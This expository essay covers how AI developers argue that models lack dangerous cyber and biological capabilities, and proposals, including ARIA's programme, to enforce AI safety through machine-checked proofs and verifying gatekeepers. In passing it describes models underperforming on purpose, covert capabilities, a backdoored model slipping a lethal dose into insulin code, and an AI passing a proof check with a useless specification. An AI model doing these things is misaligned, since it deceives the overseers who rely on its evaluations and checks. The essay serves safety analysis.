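
| Step | What the developer asserts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The main danger is a novice who uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its files | Judgment |
| Bottleneck | The novice fails unless the model can exploit flaws in software | Judgment |
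| Proxy task | Exploiting 40 test programs is no harder than exploiting a hospital's software | Judgment |
| Threshold | A model that can exploit fewer than 40% of such programs gives too little help to matter | Judgment |
| Score | The model exploits 2 of the 40 | Measurement |
| Confidence limit | Its success rate on all such programs is at most 15%, at 95% confidence | Deduction, if the 40 are a random sample |
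| Elicitation margin | Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning would at most double the rate, to 30% | Judgment |
| Conclusion | The rate stays below 40%, so the risk is acceptable | Deduction from the other steps |

The conclusion follows if everything above it is true, but five of the eight steps are judgments. The threshold is especially doubtful. Even at the measured rate of 5%, a criminal who tries 20 independent targets has a 64% chance of getting into at least one. The margin might also be too small, because in Kang and colleagues' experiment, better software around an agent slightly more than doubled its score on a cybersecurity test. The conclusion also depends on the model not having underperformed on purpose.

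A formal proof could replace the score and the confidence limit, and a proof that covered every prompt could replace part of the margin. The developer would still have to defend the other four judgments.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses numbered claims in much this way to assess the danger from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without their overseers noticing. The report also lists limitations: these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

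### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the scarce, world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic no longer relies on an inability argument for the lower threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections as a precaution because test scores were improving. It has since treated its most capable models as having reached CB-1, and depends on filters, access controls and security for the weights to keep the risk low.

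In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence, from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to develop a plan with the model's help. Of the 16 participants who worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 thought they couldn't have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were. The teams had significant problems with the software and tools around the model, so a better set-up might have produced better plans.

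Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but objects to the method, which he describes as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. He wants to know what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Each new model scores a little higher than the last, and he isn't convinced that such tests would reveal a sudden change in advance, for example if someone found a way around the models' usual failings.

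The system card (the report published with a model) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, shows that the decision depends little on test scores. Anthropic used two automated tests for CB-2, one on designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties, and one on predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability on both. On the RNA task, it did better than at least three quarters of 57 human specialists. Anthropic regards these skills as necessary but not sufficient for novel weapons work. Once a model has a necessary skill, a test for that skill no longer supports the argument that the model is unable to do such work.

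Anthropic therefore relied on expert opinion. Specialists scored the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. In a planning exercise on crop disease, however, graders couldn't reliably distinguish the work of specialist teams from that of general microbiologists, and one general team beat a specialist team on every measure. This suggests that the model can replace some specialist knowledge. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model was below the threshold because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgment was poor and its technical details were unreliable. Better prompts and software reduced some of these failings, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted.

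Most of the experts had used an earlier version of the model that was trained not to refuse. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them on chemical weapons. On the RNA task, the model had a million tokens, worth about $50, while the specialists had up to three hours. The review estimates that the specialists had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do. It also criticises Anthropic for not having outsiders check the biological and chemical assessment, though outsiders did check the assessments of some other risks.

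Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, but still restricted access to some of their biology capabilities. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that many real decisions fall into this grey area, and proposes warning levels based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't distinguish between users in this way.

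### OpenAI and Google

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two thresholds. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and as "Critical" if it could help experts create dangerous new ones. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI added safeguards because it couldn't rule the capability out, which in effect reversed the burden of proof.

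Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them, to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google has to judge how far below the critical level to set the threshold, based on how fast capabilities will grow and how much the tests miss.

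### A laboratory trial with novices

Most of these assessments measure what a model writes, or how experts rate a plan, rather than what people do in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory performance directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

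In the trial, 5.2% of the people with language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unlike a written test, the trial included the contaminated samples, clumsy pipetting and wrong turns that cause beginners to fail even when they have good instructions. High scores on virology questions therefore don't establish that a model gives a novice much practical help.

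The result is still weak evidence that the models gave no help. The percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other, so one or two more would have changed the result. The group with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

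The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The trial provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. A developer could repeat the trial for each new model, but each trial takes months, and developers now release new versions faster than that.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest results and warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. On METR's original tests, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new version of the tests adds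 tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Three skilled people each attempting a hundred 20-hour tasks would need 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

Tests also become less useful as models improve, because passing a test does not establish an upper limit on a model's ability. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research skills on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them.

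Longer tests don't solve the problem when no program can check the work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are signs of inability, but they depend on human graders, who are slow and may disagree. Biology has the same problem. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capabilities are harder to observe and measure than cyber capabilities, for which the dangerous threshold was better defined.

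Even a numerical threshold can lead to disagreement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the speed of the company's research progress, and Anthropic saw no sustained acceleration of that size for Mythos 5.1. According to Mowshowitz, METR then studied the question with access to internal data and estimated a factor of about 1.9, possibly as high as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it. Readers can't settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

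### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which calls for a safety margin that accounts for limitations such as poor elicitation. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Neither law requires formal proof that a capability is absent.

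Requiring formal verification would have a precedent. The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, reserves its highest assurance level for products with a formally verified design. But the developers of those products can specify exactly what the design must do, and nobody has written an exact specification for "gives no useful help with a weapon".

### Whether a margin is enough

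Developers argue that a release decision doesn't require certainty. Bridges and medicines are approved on the basis of tests and safety margins, and a rule requiring proof would ban every capable model, including harmless ones. Different kinds of evidence can also compensate for one another's weaknesses. If automated tests, expert ratings and trials with people all suggest that a model lacks a capability, they are less likely to all be wrong than any one of them is alone.

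This argument is reasonable for a model that the developer hosts and can withdraw if the margin turns out to be too small. It is weaker for published weights, because the margin then has to cover every elicitation method that anyone invents later.

The comparison with bridges is also flawed, because engineers know from long experience how materials fail and can choose a margin to match, while developers have only a few years of experience with elicitation. In that time, new software or a little fine-tuning has sometimes raised scores by large factors. The different kinds of evidence may also share a weakness, since the same poor set-up can lower the scores in all of them.

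Critics such as Mowshowitz and the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 accept Anthropic's conclusions about CB-2 and don't ask for proof. They want developers to state more clearly what result would change the decision, to consult more experts, and to let outsiders check the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds that in other industries a safety case lasts from early development until the system goes out of service. A system card describes what testers found before release, so an inability argument needs revising whenever someone finds a better way to use the model.

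## Proposals to base AI safety on proof

Safety cases depend heavily on judgment, which some researchers want to replace with mathematical proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only proof can guarantee control of AI systems more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, so people can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. The plan builds on proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which software comes with a proof that it meets a specification. AI is allowed to write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proof requirement to machines,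 so that a drone, a graphics chip or a DNA synthesiser would not carry out any job that lacked the required proof.

They don't expect anyone to verify language models directly, because the models' inner workings look too messy. They propose instead that neural networks discover useful algorithms, which AI would then turn into ordinary programs that are easier to verify.

They use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By this theorem, every statement that follows from a set of axioms can be proved from them. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a capable enough adversary may find out how. But failing to find a proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe, because the shortest proof may be far too long to write down. Feng and Stiller's theorem on certificates implies this for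 some models under standard assumptions.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. Its guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

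Neural network verifiers handle specifications that relate a network's inputs to its outputs. With a world model, a specification can also cover the consequences of those outputs, as in these examples from Dalrymple and colleagues.

| Task for the AI | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program from C to Rust | Which inputs the program can receive, and what an attacker can do | The new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw |
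| Screen orders for DNA | How molecular structure relates to disease | Reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and accept beneficial ones |
| Drive a car | Other road users, the weather and the car's own parts | A ranked set of rules, with a smaller set for a backup system |
| Stabilise the climate | How the climate responds to interventions | The climate stays stable and ecosystems stay healthy |

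Researchers have already solved simple cases of the first task. For the last, somebody would first have to define a healthy ecosystem mathematically.

In these designs, an output has to pass the verifier before it can affect the world. It doesn't matter how developers trained the AI or whether anyone understands it. This makes the proof much easier than a proof that a capability is absent, which has to cover every prompt. If M(x) is the model's answer to a prompt x, the whole system computes

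$$G(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification} \\ \text{a harmless default} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every output of G meets the specification, whatever M can do. Melo and colleagues' judge, which replaces unacceptable outputs, works the same way, except that here the judge is a proof checker.

### A program that has to carry a proof

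Suppose a hospital asks a language model for a program to control an insulin pump, and the specification requires that

$$0 \le \mathrm{dose}(x) \le 10 \quad \text{for every blood sugar reading } x.$$

The model submits the program dose(x) = min(10, max(0, x − 5)) with a short proof. If x is below 5, the dose is 0. If x is above 15, the dose is 10. Otherwise the dose is x − 5, which lies between 0 and 10. The checker confirms each step and accepts the program.

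Suppose an attacker has tampered with the model so that it adds a line of code that gives a dose of 500 when the reading is exactly 7.321904556. A million random tests would almost certainly miss this. But the statement about all readings is now false, so no valid proof of it exists, and the checker rejects any proof the model submits.

The model can still write deadly pump software, and the check only stops programs that break the specification. A program that always gives 10 units would pass, although it could kill a patient whose blood sugar is low. A program that gives a reasonable dose every minute instead of every few hours would also pass, because the specification doesn't mention time.

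*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the idea to the software around a language model. The model can only propose an action, such as deleting a file, and a small program with machine-checked rules decides whether to allow it. In a test on an isolated file system, this program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted and no legitimate deletions. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The unsafe actions that the program allowed revealed gaps in its rules, and a proof about those rules could not have filled them.

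### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA planned to show that AI could do valuable work, such as running energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

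ARIA has since changed the plan. In November 2025, it dropped an £18 million project to develop AI specially for this work and put the money into software tools instead. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In May 2026, his successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

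Much of the work so far is foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams designing mathematical languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and proofs. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of models of those chains. The programme ends in late 2027.

The first priority of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is now cybersecurity. Its £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers to fund three to six teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent team spends a week of each cycle trying to break what they have built. ARIA wants this test because a proof rules out bugs only relative to a specification, which may omit a real attack.

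One of the funded projects, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who works on the project, points out that this software has an unusually clean specification, because the next token is a well-defined function of the weights and the earlier tokens. A proof would show that the software computes this function correctly despite its optimizations for speed, but not which capabilities the model has. It could still help extend a model's certificate to the deployed system, where even processing prompts in batches can change a result.

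### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof applies only to the mathematical description it starts from, and critics doubt that anyone can describe the dangerous parts of the world well enough. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its software. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself, or even transistor faults in the rover's computer. Biology is even harder to describe mathematically. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

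Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that a system provably stays safe for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in 10,000 and there are a thousand steps, this is about 90%. But ε has to be estimated from evidence or judgment, so the result is only as reliable as that estimate.

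Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to consider all of them. This approach is sound, but it makes safety harder to prove. If a chatbot gives advice to a stranger, the set would include almost anything a person might do with that advice, so very little advice would count as safe.

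They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker's model only needs to be right about one plan, and the attacker can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof needs a model that includes every route to harm. Accurate predictions are not enough either, because errors in a system's observations, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) observes in *Towards Safe World Models*. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, but presents this as a vision for future research.

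Proponents' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over a safety case whose connecting steps nobody has written down, but it does not provide certainty about the world.

Some of the proposals need much less than a simulation of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For a fixed list of pathogens, the machine could compare each order with the list, and a proof about that comparison is quite feasible. But the proof would not cover a new pathogen, or a listed one that somebody orders in small pieces from several companies. In general, simpler properties are easier to prove but cover fewer of the harms that people worry about.

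A buyer also needs to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, though they list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem. Ammann also considers it an open problem to give outsiders good reason to trust that a proof is about the system in question.

### What AI theorem proving changes

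Until recently, proofs took so much work that most software had none. Donaldson reports that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Verifying it took around 27 person-years, according to ARIA, and verifying one later change took about another person-year.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Donaldson moved from formal methods to software testing after years of struggling to make proofs scale, and he now describes the best models of late 2025 as a step change. They helped him complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics that was new to him. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications that ARIA cites, language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had already solved three of the six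 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean.

In ARIA's words, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker much simpler than the AI model rejects every wrong proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro note that a long proof is far easier to find when it divides into shorter ones. If a proof is a string of 40 zeros and ones, there are about a trillion candidates. If a prover can find each half separately, there are only about two million. Proofs about programs can often be divided this way, because programmers build programs from small parts and usually have a reason for thinking that each part works. A prover can turn that reason into a formal argument.

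A trained network has no author with such reasons. Even for tiny transformers that researchers understood well, the irregular remainders in the weights made the compact proofs much weaker. AI can improve the tools, and a coding agent wrote Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. But Donaldson is less sure that AI fundamentally changes the limits of automatic verification, since a language model cannot reduce the number of states a system can be in. He suspects that AI is good at proofs because writing one is more like programming than like solving an NP-hard puzzle. If so, AI will help most where a reasonably short proof exists.

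Even if proofs become easy to produce, they still need an exact statement to prove. Nobody has a test for "gives useful help with a weapon" that could go into such a statement. Claims that people can state exactly may be false, and even a powerful prover can't prove a false claim. For example, the claim that no prompt will make a model output a given text is false for almost any model that can copy text.

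Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. This would probably catch mistakes like the missing time limit in the insulin example. But a proof checker cannot detect that a specification is wrong, as Donaldson warns, so an AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can pass the check by proving something true that does not make anyone safer. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people audit them.

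### Why released weights escape the guarantee

A gatekeeper protects people only while the model's outputs have to pass through it. In the notation above, the guarantee applies to G, not to M. If a developer publishes M's weights, anyone can run M without the checker, and the proof does not limit what M outputs.

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate this, noting that the weights of a powerful language model leaked within a week of Meta giving researchers access to it. They propose a global standard under which powerful chips would run only code that carries a proof of compliance. The standard would not affect chips that people already own.

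It is also unclear what the new chips would check. Harmful and harmless models can run on the same program with different weights, so a proof that the program does its arithmetic correctly doesn't exclude the harmful ones. A proof that a particular set of weights never gives useful help with a weapon would exclude them, but nobody knows how to state or prove that claim. The chip could instead require a digital signature from an approved body. Safety would then depend on that body's judgment about the model, and it would have little evidence beyond the tests that developers already use.

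Proof can still be useful after a release if the check is somewhere the attacker can't remove it. A hospital's verified software resists the attacks that its proof covers, whichever model the attacker uses, and a DNA company can screen an order whichever model designed the sequence. The British programme has taken roughly this direction. ARIA explains that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and it now concentrates on protecting the systems that such AI could attack. Even perfect software would stop only some of these attacks. ARIA estimates that 30% to 40% of cyberattack costs come from attacks that don't involve phishing, other deception of people or compromised suppliers.
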